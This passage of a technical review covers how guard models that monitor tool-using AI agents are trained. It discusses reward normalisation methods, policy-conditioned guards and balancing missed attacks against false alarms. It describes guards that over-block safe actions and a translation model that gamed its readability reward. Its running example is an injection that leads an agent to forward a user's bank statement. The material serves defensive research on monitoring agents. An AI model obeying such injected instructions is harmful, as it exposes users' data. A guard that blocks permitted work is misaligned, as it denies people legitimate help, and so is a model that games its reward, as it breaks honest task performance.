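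When policies conflict, the guard has no rule for deciding which one to follow. A company policy might let the agent send statements to an approved accountant, while a data-protection policy requires the user's confirmation each time. A guard that retrieves both still cannot determine whether the agent may send a statement without confirmation. The operator would have to rank the policies, and the training data would need examples in which that ranking determines the verdict. *RePolicy* leaves conflicts and the combination of several policies to future work.

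*AdaGuard* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It trains a guard to identify every rule in a given policy that an agent has violated, using a reward that covers the structured verdict. This training encourages the guard to keep checking for violations after finding the first.

### Guards that are given the policy

*DynaGuard* (2025) presents an earlier guard that enforces user-defined policies. It receives the policy instead of looking one up, and it can explain the violations it finds. Like RePolicy, it was trained with SFT and then GRPO. When the RePolicy researchers gave the 4-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard the same candidate policies as their own guard, it averaged an F1 of 76.52 on the six test sets, compared with 88.15 for RePolicy. RePolicy had also trained on thousands of agent trajectories, whereas DynaGuard was designed to check text, so the gap does not show that selecting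 policies works better than receiving them.

Wen and colleagues built PolicyGuardBench, a more direct test of whether a guard can apply a given policy. It has about 60,000 pairs, each consisting of a web agent's trajectory and one policy, and the guard must decide whether the agent violated the policy. Some violations only appear when several actions are added up, such as when a shopping basket goes over a $200 limit. The pairs use only 733 different trajectories, so each appears with about 80 policies on average, and the right answer can change from one policy to the next.

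The ability to recognize generally unsafe content helps little on this test. Llama Guard 3 had an accuracy of 42.5% and an F1 of 59.5, almost exactly what it would get by flagging every pair. PolicyGuard-4B, which Wen and colleagues trained on the benchmark with SFT alone, reached 90.1% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for a general model of the same size and family. About 90% of PolicyGuard-4B's errors were missed violations. If violations are as common in the test set as in the whole benchmark, it missed about one in five violations but wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the compliant pairs.

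The labels limit how much these scores can show. A language model assigned most of them, and when people relabelled 287 pairs, they agreed with 89.8% of the original labels. A guard with 90% accuracy therefore matches the labels about as often as people do.

In a live simulation, PolicyGuard-4B checked a web agent's actions before they ran and made the agent try again after a violation. The share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a policy rose from 10.2% to 16.3%.

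PolicyGuardBench tests whether a guard's verdict depends on the policy it receives, which RePolicy's training and evaluation largely leave out. Each trajectory in PolicyTraj-20K has a single safety label, and the labels in the six test sets stay the same whichever policies the guard receives. RePolicy could therefore learn to choose the right policy and give the right verdict without letting the policy's text affect the verdict. An operator needs to know that the guard will change its verdict when the rules change, for example by allowing the statement to go to the accountant under one policy and flagging it under another. *AdaGuard* builds its dataset around such cases, changing either the rules or the agent's actions and recording which violations result.

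## How weights and normalisation turn several rewards into one training signal

TS-Guard, StepGuard and RePolicy add their reward components into one number before GRPO compares the rollouts. Training can instead compare the rollouts on each component separately and then add the results. The order affects which answers training encourages and how much the designer's weights count.

### What GRPO loses by adding first

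Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, illustrate the problem with two rollouts and two components, each worth 0 or 1. A rollout's total can be 0, 1 or 2. The advantages below use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$:

| Totals of the two rollouts | Add, then normalise (GRPO) | Normalise each, then add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
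| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When GRPO compares two rollouts, the better one receives the same advantage whether it is better on both questions or on only one. GRPO still ranks the rollouts correctly, but it loses the size of the difference, and so how strongly this input should count compared with others in the batch.

In larger groups, GRPO's advantages also don't reflect which questions a rollout got right. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if the competing rollouts stay the same, a rollout's advantage depends only on the total of its reward components. This is why TS-Guard's equal weights produce ties between right and wrong verdicts.

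### Normalising each component separately

GDPO normalises first. Let $r_{k,i}$ be the score of rollout $i$ on component $k$, and let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of that component within the group. The algorithm computes an advantage for each component and adds them with weights $w_k$:

$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad S_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i}.$$

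It then normalises the sums over the whole batch, which contains the rollouts for many inputs:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{S_i - \mu_B}{\sigma_B + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the sums in the batch. Each component's advantages add up to zero within a group, so $\mu_B$ is zero and the last step only divides every sum by the same number. This division keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds components. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, some runs failed to converge.

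Normalising each component separately recovers fewer distinctions than Liu and colleagues suggest. They describe three rollouts that score 1, 1 and 0 on one component and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives zero advantages, and they state that GDPO gives non-zero ones. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also zero, because the normalised scores are +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15 on one component and −0.58, −0.58 and +1.15 on the other, and they cancel exactly. The same happens whenever only two components vary and all the totals are equal.

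This applies to TS-Guard's tie between rollouts that detect nothing wrong and rollouts that wrongly blame the user, miss the attack and block the call. In such a group, the answer about the user's request is right exactly when the verdict is wrong, so the two normalised rewards cancel and GDPO provides no training signal either.

When three components vary across rollouts, GDPO can give different scores to rollouts with the same total reward. If two of four rollouts get only the request right, one gets only the attack link right and one gets only the verdict right, their normalised rewards sum to −0.13 for each of the first two and +0.13 for each of the last two. The last two score higher because fewer rollouts got those answers right.

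### Results on tool calling

Liu and colleagues tested the method on models that call tools. The format reward was 1 for a correctly structured output and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward, from −3 to 3, compared the tool names, parameter names and parameter values with a reference answer. They trained on 4,000 examples with four rollouts for each, and averaged the results of five runs. These are the figures for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calling (in per cent):

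| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |

Compared with GRPO, GDPO improved accuracy by 2.6 points and correct formatting by 4.3 points. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for formatting.

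The third row shows a simpler remedy, in which GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Totals of 0 and 2 then give larger advantages than totals of 0 and 1, but the model never learned the format, probably because correctness can vary by six points and format by only one. When the four rollouts tie on correctness and differ only in format, dividing by the standard deviation makes their advantages about as large as those from a difference in correctness. Without the division, they stay small next to the advantages from differences in correctness elsewhere in the batch.

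### One group of answers about the inbox

Return to the proposed forwarding of the bank statement, and suppose that four rollouts answer TS-Guard's three questions as follows, with 1 for a right answer:

| Rollout | Request | Attack link | Verdict | What the guard does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | Blocks the theft for the right reasons |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | Understands the attack but allows the theft |
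| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | Blocks the theft but wrongly blames the user |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | Same as B |

The next table compares three ways of turning these scores into advantages. The gated reward is the verdict score times $(1 + \text{request} + \text{link})/3$, so a wrong verdict gets a reward of zero. The figures are illustrative, calculated with the sample standard deviation, and don't come from any of the papers. The middle column leaves out GDPO's batch step, which would not change the order.

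| Rollout | Equal-weight sum | Separate normalisation | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.50 | +1.37 | +1.17 |
| B | −0.50 | −0.37 | −0.83 |
| C | −0.50 | −0.63 | +0.50 |
| D | −0.50 | −0.37 | −0.83 |

All three methods favour A, but only the gated reward also encourages C. The equal-weight sum treats C like the two rollouts that allow the theft, and separate normalisation penalises C more than either of those rollouts.

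C does badly under separate normalisation because its mistake is rare. It is the only rollout to get the request wrong, so it loses 1.50. Half of the group gets the verdict wrong, so C gains only 0.87 for getting it right. Dividing by each component's standard deviation penalises a rare mistake more than a common one, whatever the questions are.

Doubling the verdict's weight would give C a small positive advantage with either of the two ungated methods. But under separate normalisation, the weight the verdict needs depends on the group. If a single rollout out of 16 blames the user and the verdicts split evenly, the verdict's weight must be more than 2.07 times the request's for that rollout to rank above those that understand the request but allow the theft.

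RePolicy gives the verdict a weight of 0.6 and the policy a weight of 0.3, so a plain sum always ranks a right verdict above a wrong one. If each reward were normalised separately, the ranking would not always hold. Suppose half the rollouts in a group of 16 have the right verdict, and only one of the 16 has the wrong policy. If that rollout has the right verdict, it would get −0.56, while rollouts with the right policy and the wrong verdict would get −0.52.

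Separate normalisation can also work in the verdict's favour. Suppose that only one of 16 rollouts blocks the theft, and that this rollout is among the eight that wrongly blame the user. With equal weights on the request and the verdict, a plain sum gives it the same total as the eight that get the request right and allow the theft. Separate normalisation gives it an advantage of +2.87, against +0.74 for those eight, because being right about the verdict is now the unusual achievement. (These figures and those for RePolicy divide by $G$, as the formulas for GRPO did earlier.)

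In both situations, a gate ensures that a rollout with the right verdict ranks above one with the wrong verdict. If every component is zero when the verdict is wrong, a rollout with the wrong verdict gets the lowest possible score on each. A rollout with the right verdict then ranks higher for any positive weights, however rare its other mistakes are. The designer can therefore combine a gate with separate normalisation. In the group of four, gating the request and attack-link scores and then normalising each component gives A +3.23, C +1.23, and B and D −2.23.

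### A component that varies more has more influence

The effect of rare and common mistakes follows from a general rule. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how closely the final advantage follows each component when GRPO adds them first. For a very large group, the correlation is

$$\text{Corr}(R_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + X_k}{\sigma\,\sigma_k},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total reward and $X_k$ is the sum of the covariances between component $k$ and the others. If the components are unrelated, $X_k$ is zero and the correlation is $\sigma_k/\sigma$. A component that varies more among the rollouts therefore has more influence on training.

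Like GDPO, MO-GRPO normalises each component before adding them, but it doesn't normalise the sum across the batch. If the $K$ components are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on a choice among 50 options with three noisy rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the low-noise rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. They then trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. For Llama-3.2-3B, the results were:

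| Model | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The preferences in the last column come from another language model and were not used in training. The model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its translations was in simple English and had a readability score of 0.99.

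The components of a guard's reward are usually 0 or 1, so their scales can't differ as much. If the guard gets a component right with probability $p$, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is largest at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks as the guard masters the question. Suppose a guard judges the request correctly 95% of the time and gives the right verdict 70% of the time, with unrelated errors and equal weights:

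| Component | Standard deviation | Correlation with advantage, plain sum | Correlation with advantage, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Verdict | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

In this case, with a plain sum, most of the training already goes towards the verdict, where the guard has more to learn. Normalising each reward separately gives more influence to a question the guard has nearly mastered. The translation experiment, in which one reward overwhelmed the other, is therefore a poor guide to how separate normalisation would affect a guard like this.

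### Why weights do not reliably set priorities

With plain GRPO, a component's weight has no effect when the rollouts in a group differ only on that component. The weight multiplies both the difference from the mean and the standard deviation, so it cancels:

$$A_i = \frac{w\,(r_i - \mu)}{w\,\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

For example, when all 16 rollouts in a RePolicy group have the right format and verdict, the reward for choosing the policy produces the same advantages with its weight of 0.3 as it would with a weight of 1. This will happen in more groups as the guard gets better at the verdict.

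*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) documents a severe case in agents trained with GRPO. The researchers added a reward at each step and varied its coefficient tenfold. The largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9 with no trend, and the agent's performance collapsed at every coefficient. Their implementation computed the standard deviation over pooled individual steps, which allowed much larger advantages than comparing whole runs would.

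GDPO avoids this cancellation because it normalises each component before applying the weights, then divides by a standard deviation shared by the whole batch. With RePolicy's weights, a group whose responses differ only in their choice of policy would then get advantages half the size of those in a group whose responses differ in the same proportion on the verdict. This is a reason to normalise components separately, regardless of how many distinct advantages that produces.

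Weights can still fail if one component is much easier to learn. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens. Writing less is easier to learn than solving harder problems. In similar training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness initially fell.

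In one experiment, the larger model was trained with length weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, while the correctness weight stayed at 1. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25, so gradual changes in the weight did not produce gradual changes in behaviour.

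They then paid the length reward only for correct answers, which is the same kind of gate that StepGuard puts on its risk category. On AIME, the original model answered 55.4% of the questions correctly and exceeded the length limit 85.6% of the time. After training, the figures were (in per cent):

| Training | Correct, ordinary length reward | Correct, gated | Too long, ordinary | Too long, gated |
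|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2 | 53.3 | 2.1 | 29.2 |
| GDPO | 53.1 | 57.7 | 0.2 | 12.3 |

On AIME, the gate improved accuracy with both GRPO and GDPO but also led to more long answers. Only GDPO with the gate did better than the original model. These gains are somewhat uncertain because AIME has 30 questions, so even with 16 attempts at each, a difference of 4.4 points is little more than one question. On the four other mathematics tests, the gate lowered GRPO's accuracy on three and left it unchanged on one.

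With the gate in place, the weight also worked as intended, and lowering it from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers. This may be the more useful finding for guards, because once the reward depends on a correct verdict, the designer can use the remaining weights for smaller adjustments, such as how much to value the risk category relative to the policy.

An easy subtask, such as identifying an injection, may do less harm in a guard's reward than an easy length reward did in mathematics. Length competes with correctness because a shorter answer leaves the model less room to solve a problem, whereas identifying an injection usually helps a guard reach the right verdict.

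### What a weighted sum can reach

Even with perfectly behaved weights, a designer can't always get the desired compromise. Suppose that limits on a small model allow only three outcomes of training:

| Guard | Right verdict | Right risk category |
|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 40% |
| Q | 80% | 60% |
| R | 70% | 90% |

No guard is better than another on both questions, so an operator might reasonably want Q. But no fixed weights give Q the highest weighted average. With two thirds of the weight on the verdict, P and R both average 76.7% and Q averages 73.3%. P has the highest average when the verdict gets more weight than that, and R does when it gets less.

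On a graph with one component on each axis, maximising a weighted sum finds the point where a straight line, moved in from outside, first touches the trade-off curve. This method can reach any part of the curve that bulges outwards, but not the dents. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives this as a reason to change the weights during training, since language models can produce trade-off curves with dents. Few operators would want a guard whose standard changes at random, but choosing randomly between P and R for each check could also improve on Q. Using P 40% of the time would give averages of 80% and 70%.

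A gated reward also favours guards that get both the verdict and the category right on the same input. The average of a summed reward depends only on how often each answer is right. Suppose two guards each get 80% of verdicts and 80% of categories right. The first makes both mistakes on the same inputs, so both answers are right 80% of the time. The second makes them on different inputs, so both are right only 60% of the time. An equal-weight sum gives both guards an average reward of 0.8, while StepGuard's gated reward gives the first 0.8 and the second 0.7.

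### Weights that change during training

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* proposes two ways to adjust reward weights during training. One adjusts them according to how much a new result improves on the best trade-offs found so far. The other gives more weight to rewards whose gradients, the directions in which they would change the model's parameters, fit the overall direction of training. The paper reports better trade-offs in fewer training steps than with fixed weights.

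The gradient method is expensive because the trainer must compute a separate gradient for each reward. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, measured an increase of 159% to 189% in the time per training step with two rewards. Their own method adds less than 3%. For each component, it computes the coefficient of variation over the batch, and sets the weights in proportion:

$$CV_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{CV_k}{\sum_l CV_l}.$$

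The full formula adds a small constant to each mean and shifts any rewards that can be zero or negative. A component on which nearly all answers score well has a low coefficient of variation and gets little weight. With GDPO, the method multiplies the weights by the number of components and applies them to the normalised scores.

The idea behind SAW is that models master different rewards at different times. Once a model has nearly mastered a component, the remaining differences may be mostly noise, and GDPO enlarges them by normalising each component separately. In an example with four rollouts, He and colleagues show that differences of 0.05 on a nearly mastered component become advantages of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 from a real improvement on the other component. This reverses the ranking of two rollouts. GRPO has a related weakness because it also divides by a standard deviation.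 *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that GRPO's updates become noisier for inputs whose rewards barely vary.

He and colleagues used the same tool-calling data as the GDPO experiments and tested on a newer version of the leaderboard. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent:

| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55 | 36.27 |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53 | 36.35 |
| GDPO | 33.82 | 35.58 |
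| GDPO with SAW | 34.02 | 36.62 |

Adapting the weights raised the score in all four comparisons, by 1.04 points in one and by one point or less in the other three. Each score is the average of four evaluations, which reduces noise from testing but not variation between training runs. GDPO scored higher than GRPO with the smaller model and lower with the larger one, although Liu and colleagues had found GDPO better at both sizes.

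This kind of weighting could shift a guard's training away from the verdict. The coefficient of variation of a 0-or-1 component is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the guard's success rate, so it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. If the guard is right about the verdict 90% of the time and about the risk category 30% of the time, SAW would put 18% of the weight on the verdict and 82% on the category. The category may be hard because its labels are ambiguous, and the extra weight would then mainly amplify the ambiguity. He and colleagues let the designer multiply the adaptive weights by fixed priorities. A guard would probably need such priorities, or a gate, to keep the verdict first.

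### Later tests of separate normalisation

Two later methods give clearer support for GDPO's approach, both where the rewards have very different scales. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without using correct answers. One reward measured how many rollouts agreed on an answer, and the other measured the model's confidence in its own text. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward had about ten times as much influence on the updates as the agreement reward, and accuracy fell. Normalising each reward separately corrected the imbalance, but training still deteriorated around step 240 unless they also penalised the tokens that most reduced the variety of the model's answers.

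In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) normalised accuracy and speed rewards separately to train language models that write several tokens at once. This produced fewer tied advantages and more stable training. They also had to discard any problem that every rollout got wrong, because speed would then be the only thing left to reward. An additive guard reward has the same weakness when every rollout misses an attack.

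Ye and colleagues applied the method to image captions, with continuous scores for correctness, coverage and language quality, and reported better results than with GRPO. They too used a gate, which counts the language score only if the caption's length is reasonable compared with a reference.

The evidence is weaker where a reward combines many related checks. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained models to write code with seven components, including valid syntax, successful execution and passing all the tests. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four test sets, in per cent:

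| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5B | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3B | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7B | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO performed about as well as GRPO except with the largest model. CorrGRPO, the researchers' own method, did better than both at every size. It keeps the plain sum, and therefore the order of the rollouts, but divides by a number based on the correlations between components instead of the standard deviation of the total. The change therefore affects only how strongly each group of rollouts counts in the batch. In the inbox example, C would still tie with B and D. If CorrGRPO's gains hold up, they suggest that a good part of GRPO's difficulty with several rewards comes from the size of its updates across inputs, and less from the order within each group.

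The same paper also trained agents on AgentDojo, with one point for completing the user's task and one for resisting the injected instruction. On ASB, which was not in the training data, a combined measure of usefulness and resistance rose from 31.4% with GRPO to 47.9% with CorrGRPO for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 57.4% to 58.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one. These experiments cover agents rather than guards and do not include GDPO.

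*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning experiments, reports the most negative results for GDPO. Four variants failed to beat a single gated reward. The account attributes this to separate normalisation diluting the correctness signal, and recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. The evidence against GDPO is limited, because one of the four runs was unstable and another ran out of memory. However, the recommendation agrees with the inbox calculation and the gated length reward.

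Separate normalisation also leaves the designer to choose priorities. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes separate normalisation as another implicit way of weighting rewards, which can still pull the model in conflicting directions. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, says GDPO is limited because it treats safety as one of five normalised components. With equal weights, a guard's verdict would likewise count no more than any one subtask.

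Among the agent guards discussed so far, only the diagnostic model in AgentDoG 1.5 uses GDPO, and its reward leaves out the verdict. If the model's final accuracies on ATBench roughly match its success rates within a group, a right label's advantage would exceed a wrong label's by about 0.69 for the source of the risk, 0.67 for the failure mode and 0.83 for the harm, before the batch step. These differences are nearly proportional to the weights, so plain GRPO would probably have balanced the three labels in much the same way. The choice of method would matter more for a guard that almost always gets one component right but often gets another wrong. No published experiment covered here compares the two methods on an agent guard that gives a verdict.

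## Trading missed attacks against false alarms

Component weights set how much the verdict counts relative to a guard's other answers, but they don't distinguish between the two kinds of wrong verdict. Letting an unsafe action pass is called under-defence, and blocking a safe one is called over-defence. If the reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the guard receives 0 both for allowing the theft of a bank statement and for needlessly blocking an email.

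Let $m$ be the share of unsafe actions that a guard misses and $f$ the share of safe actions that it flags. If a share $q$ of all actions is unsafe, a miss costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, the average cost per action is

$$\text{cost} = q\,C_m\,m + (1-q)\,C_f\,f.$$

Training with a plain verdict reward minimises this sum with $C_m = C_f$ and $q$ taken from the training data. Half of StepGuard's training data are unsafe, so both error rates count equally. In ordinary use, unsafe actions are presumably much rarer. Suppose 1% of actions are unsafe and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The sum is then proportional to $0.2m + 0.99f$, so an extra percentage point of false alarms adds about five times as much to it as an extra point of misses. At that 1% rate, an extra point of misses adds more only if a miss is over 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

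False alarms also add up over a task. With StepGuard's 4.22 checks per task, a guard that wrongly flags 5% of safe calls would interrupt about one in five harmless tasks, if its errors are independent.

### Guards err in opposite directions

Zheng and colleagues compared four models by the percentage of safe cases and of unsafe cases that each judged correctly. The flip rates measure how unstable the verdicts are within each class.

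| Model | Safe cases right | Unsafe cases right | Flip rate, safe | Flip rate, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG (4B) | 26.5 | 98.8 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 42.3 | 96.4 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| TS-Guard | 94.4 | 74.7 | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (untrained) | 98.9 | 22.2 | 0.5 | 8.9 |

AgentDoG flags nearly three quarters of safe cases, while TS-Guard misses a quarter of unsafe ones. AgentDoG is a fine-tuned version of the Qwen model, so the first and last rows show the effect of that training, which moved the model from one extreme, missing attacks, to the other, raising false alarms.

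The same thing happened to StepGuard, which also starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. After SFT it was right on 91.1% of unsafe cases but only 69.3% of safe ones. Its SFT examples were balanced between the two classes, so class imbalance cannot explain the gap. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* found the same tendency after heavy SFT on user queries.

Each model's verdicts are less stable on the class it handles badly, but every flip rate is under 9%, far below the error rate in that class, so most of the errors seem consistent. This is a problem for GRPO, which learns nothing from an input when all the rollouts make the same mistake.

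Over-defence also appears in live tests. *TACT-Bench* (2026) put two defences in front of customer-service tools and measured the share of state-changing calls each one blocked. Across the agents tested, Policy-Guard blocked 20.7% to 57.5% of these calls in adversarial runs, but also 18.4% to 38.3% in benign runs. Tool-Guard blocked 5.0% to 25.0% in adversarial runs and 0% to 5.9% in benign runs. Policy-Guard's false alarms were concentrated on a few tools, including those for refunds, returns and password resets. StepGuard also raises false alarms on sensitive tools.

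### How Balance-GRPO shifts the weight

Balance-GRPO, the method Zheng and colleagues developed for StepGuard, leaves the rewards and the choice of inputs alone. It changes how strongly each input counts, depending on whether the guard is currently doing worse on safe or unsafe cases. Each update works as follows:

1. The guard writes eight rollouts for each of 64 inputs. The program scores them with StepGuard's gated reward and computes the usual GRPO advantages $A_{i,j}$ for input $i$ and rollout $j$.
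2. It computes a class-count factor, which gives more weight to the class with fewer inputs in the batch. If $n_k$ of the $|\mathcal{B}|$ inputs have label $k$, the factor for that class is $c_k = |\mathcal{B}|/(2n_k)$, kept within fixed limits.
3. It measures the accuracy gap on the batch, $\Delta = \text{Acc}_{\text{safe}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{unsafe}}$.
4. It subtracts a target gap $g_0$. If the result lies within a dead band of 0.02 around zero, it counts as zero, so the method does not react to trivial differences. The program also limits extreme values. Call the outcome $\bar{\Delta}$.
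5. It computes an accuracy factor for each class, with $\lambda = 2$:

$$\omega_{\text{safe}} = 1 + \lambda\max(-\bar{\Delta}, 0), \qquad \omega_{\text{unsafe}} = 1 + \lambda\max(\bar{\Delta}, 0).$$

6. It multiplies every advantage by both factors for the input's class, $A'_{i,j} = c\,\omega\,A_{i,j}$, and updates the guard with the result.

Only the class whose accuracy is below its target gets an accuracy factor above 1. A designer can set the target to favour one class. By setting $g_0 = -0.05$, for example, the designer would aim for accuracy five percentage points higher on unsafe cases than on safe ones.

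This example uses a batch of 28 safe and 36 unsafe inputs and sets the target gap to zero, because the implementation details list no value for it.

| | Safe inputs | Unsafe inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 168 of 224 (75%) | 252 of 288 (87.5%) |
| Class-count factor | 64/56 = 1.14 | 64/72 = 0.89 |
| Accuracy factor | 1 + 2 × 0.125 = 1.25 | 1 |
| Multiplier on the advantage | 1.43 | 0.89 |

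Suppose one of the safe inputs is the user's own request to forward the statement to an accountant. Six rollouts allow it with the right category and two block it. Plain GRPO gives these two groups advantages of +0.58 and −1.73, and Balance-GRPO changes them to +0.82 and −2.47. For an unsafe input with six correct rollouts and two that miss the attack, Balance-GRPO gives +0.51 and −1.54. Training on this batch therefore discourages blocking the accountant's email more strongly than missing a theft.

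Zheng and colleagues keep the effective weight between 0.75 and 1.5. If this limit applies to the combined multiplier, then in a batch with equal numbers of each class, the correction stops growing once the gap reaches 25 points. The gap after SFT was 21.8 points, just below that threshold.

The multiplier cannot help when all eight rollouts block a safe action, because their advantages are all zero. It also magnifies differences unrelated to false alarms. If all eight rollouts correctly allow an action but disagree about the risk category, a multiplier of 1.43 strengthens the training signal about categories.

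### Comparison with simpler methods

Zheng and colleagues compared Balance-GRPO with plain GRPO and two simpler remedies for over-defence. One draws 70% of the inputs from the safe class. The other multiplies all advantages by fixed weights, 1.5 for safe inputs and 0.5 for unsafe ones. The gap in this table is safe accuracy minus unsafe accuracy:

| Training | Safe cases right | Unsafe cases right | Gap | Accuracy | F1 |
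|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.3 | 91.1 | −21.8 | 79.7 | 81.0 |
| GRPO | 75.3 | 88.3 | −13.0 | 81.5 | 81.9 |
| GRPO, more safe inputs | 84.5 | 76.2 | +8.3 | 81.4 | 80.1 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 85.4 | 77.5 | +7.9 | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| Balance-GRPO | 78.4 | 86.4 | −8.0 | 82.2 | 82.1 |

Fixed weights and Balance-GRPO err in opposite directions, but they look equally well balanced because the paper reports the gap without its sign. Fixed weights overshot and produced a guard that misses 22.5% of unsafe cases, compared with 13.6% for Balance-GRPO.

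The fixed weights were also rather extreme, with a ratio of 3 to 1, while the limits of 0.75 and 1.5 keep Balance-GRPO's ratio to at most 2 to 1. A milder fixed ratio might have performed nearly as well as Balance-GRPO. Linear interpolation between the results for GRPO and fixed weights gives 85.0% accuracy on unsafe cases at 78.4% accuracy on safe ones. Balance-GRPO reached 86.4% on unsafe cases, so its advantage over a well-chosen fixed weight is probably no more than a point or two. Its practical benefit is that the designer does not have to find the right ratio by trial and error.

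Compared with plain GRPO, Balance-GRPO mostly trades one kind of error for the other, lowering false alarms by 3.1 points and raising misses by 1.9. If 1% of actions are unsafe, this trade is worthwhile under the cost formula unless a miss is more than about 160 times as harmful as a false alarm. By the same formula, an operator for whom a miss is 50 times as harmful would do better still with the fixed-weight guard, despite its lower accuracy on unsafe cases. Equal accuracy on the two classes is therefore a convenient target, but it may not be the right one.

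The method may cause part of the remaining gap, because its correction is proportional to the gap and so shrinks as the gap narrows. At a gap of 8 points, the accuracy factor is only 1.16, which may be too small to offset whatever still pushes the guard towards over-defence.

The class-count factor had a smaller effect, making F1 less sensitive to the mix of safe and unsafe rollouts. With the accuracy factor turned off, Zheng and colleagues changed that mix from 25:75 to 75:25. F1 changed by 1.92 points with plain GRPO and by 0.74 with the class-count factor. Plain GRPO reached the highest accuracy in that experiment, 84.0%, at the 75:25 mix. The main comparison reported only 81.4% for the 70% mix, so the test conditions probably differed.

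Balance-GRPO also worked in the other direction, starting from the untrained Qwen model, which misses most attacks. It closed the gap faster than plain GRPO and reached a higher F1 averaged over the two classes.

On the 100 agent runs checked by hand, it correctly classified 76% of safe runs, up from 68%, and 88% of unsafe runs, up from 82%. With 50 runs in each class, that is seven more correct verdicts in total. Each method in these comparisons appears to have been trained only once. Repeated evaluations of the same guard gave stable results, but they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

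### The effect on a running agent

The benefit is clearer when the guard protects a live agent. Besides AgentDojo, Zheng and colleagues used AgentDyn, which has longer, open-ended tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Some of its third-party instructions are helpful, so a guard that distrusts all of them will block steps the task needs. All figures are in per cent:

| Guard | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: utility | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility |
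|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 89.7 | 21.2 | 73.3 |
| StepGuard with plain GRPO | 0.9 | 85.3 | 9.0 | 60.0 |
| StepGuard with Balance-GRPO | 1.2 | 90.7 | 9.3 | 66.7 |

Balance-GRPO raised utility by 5.4 points on AgentDojo and 6.7 on AgentDyn, while attack success rose by 0.3 points on each. These gains in live tasks were larger than the three-point improvement on recorded safe cases, plausibly because a single false alarm can spoil a task with several calls. The AgentDyn gain is less certain because it may amount to only four tasks. The utilities reported for AgentDyn are all multiples of 1/60, which suggests that it was run on 60 tasks.

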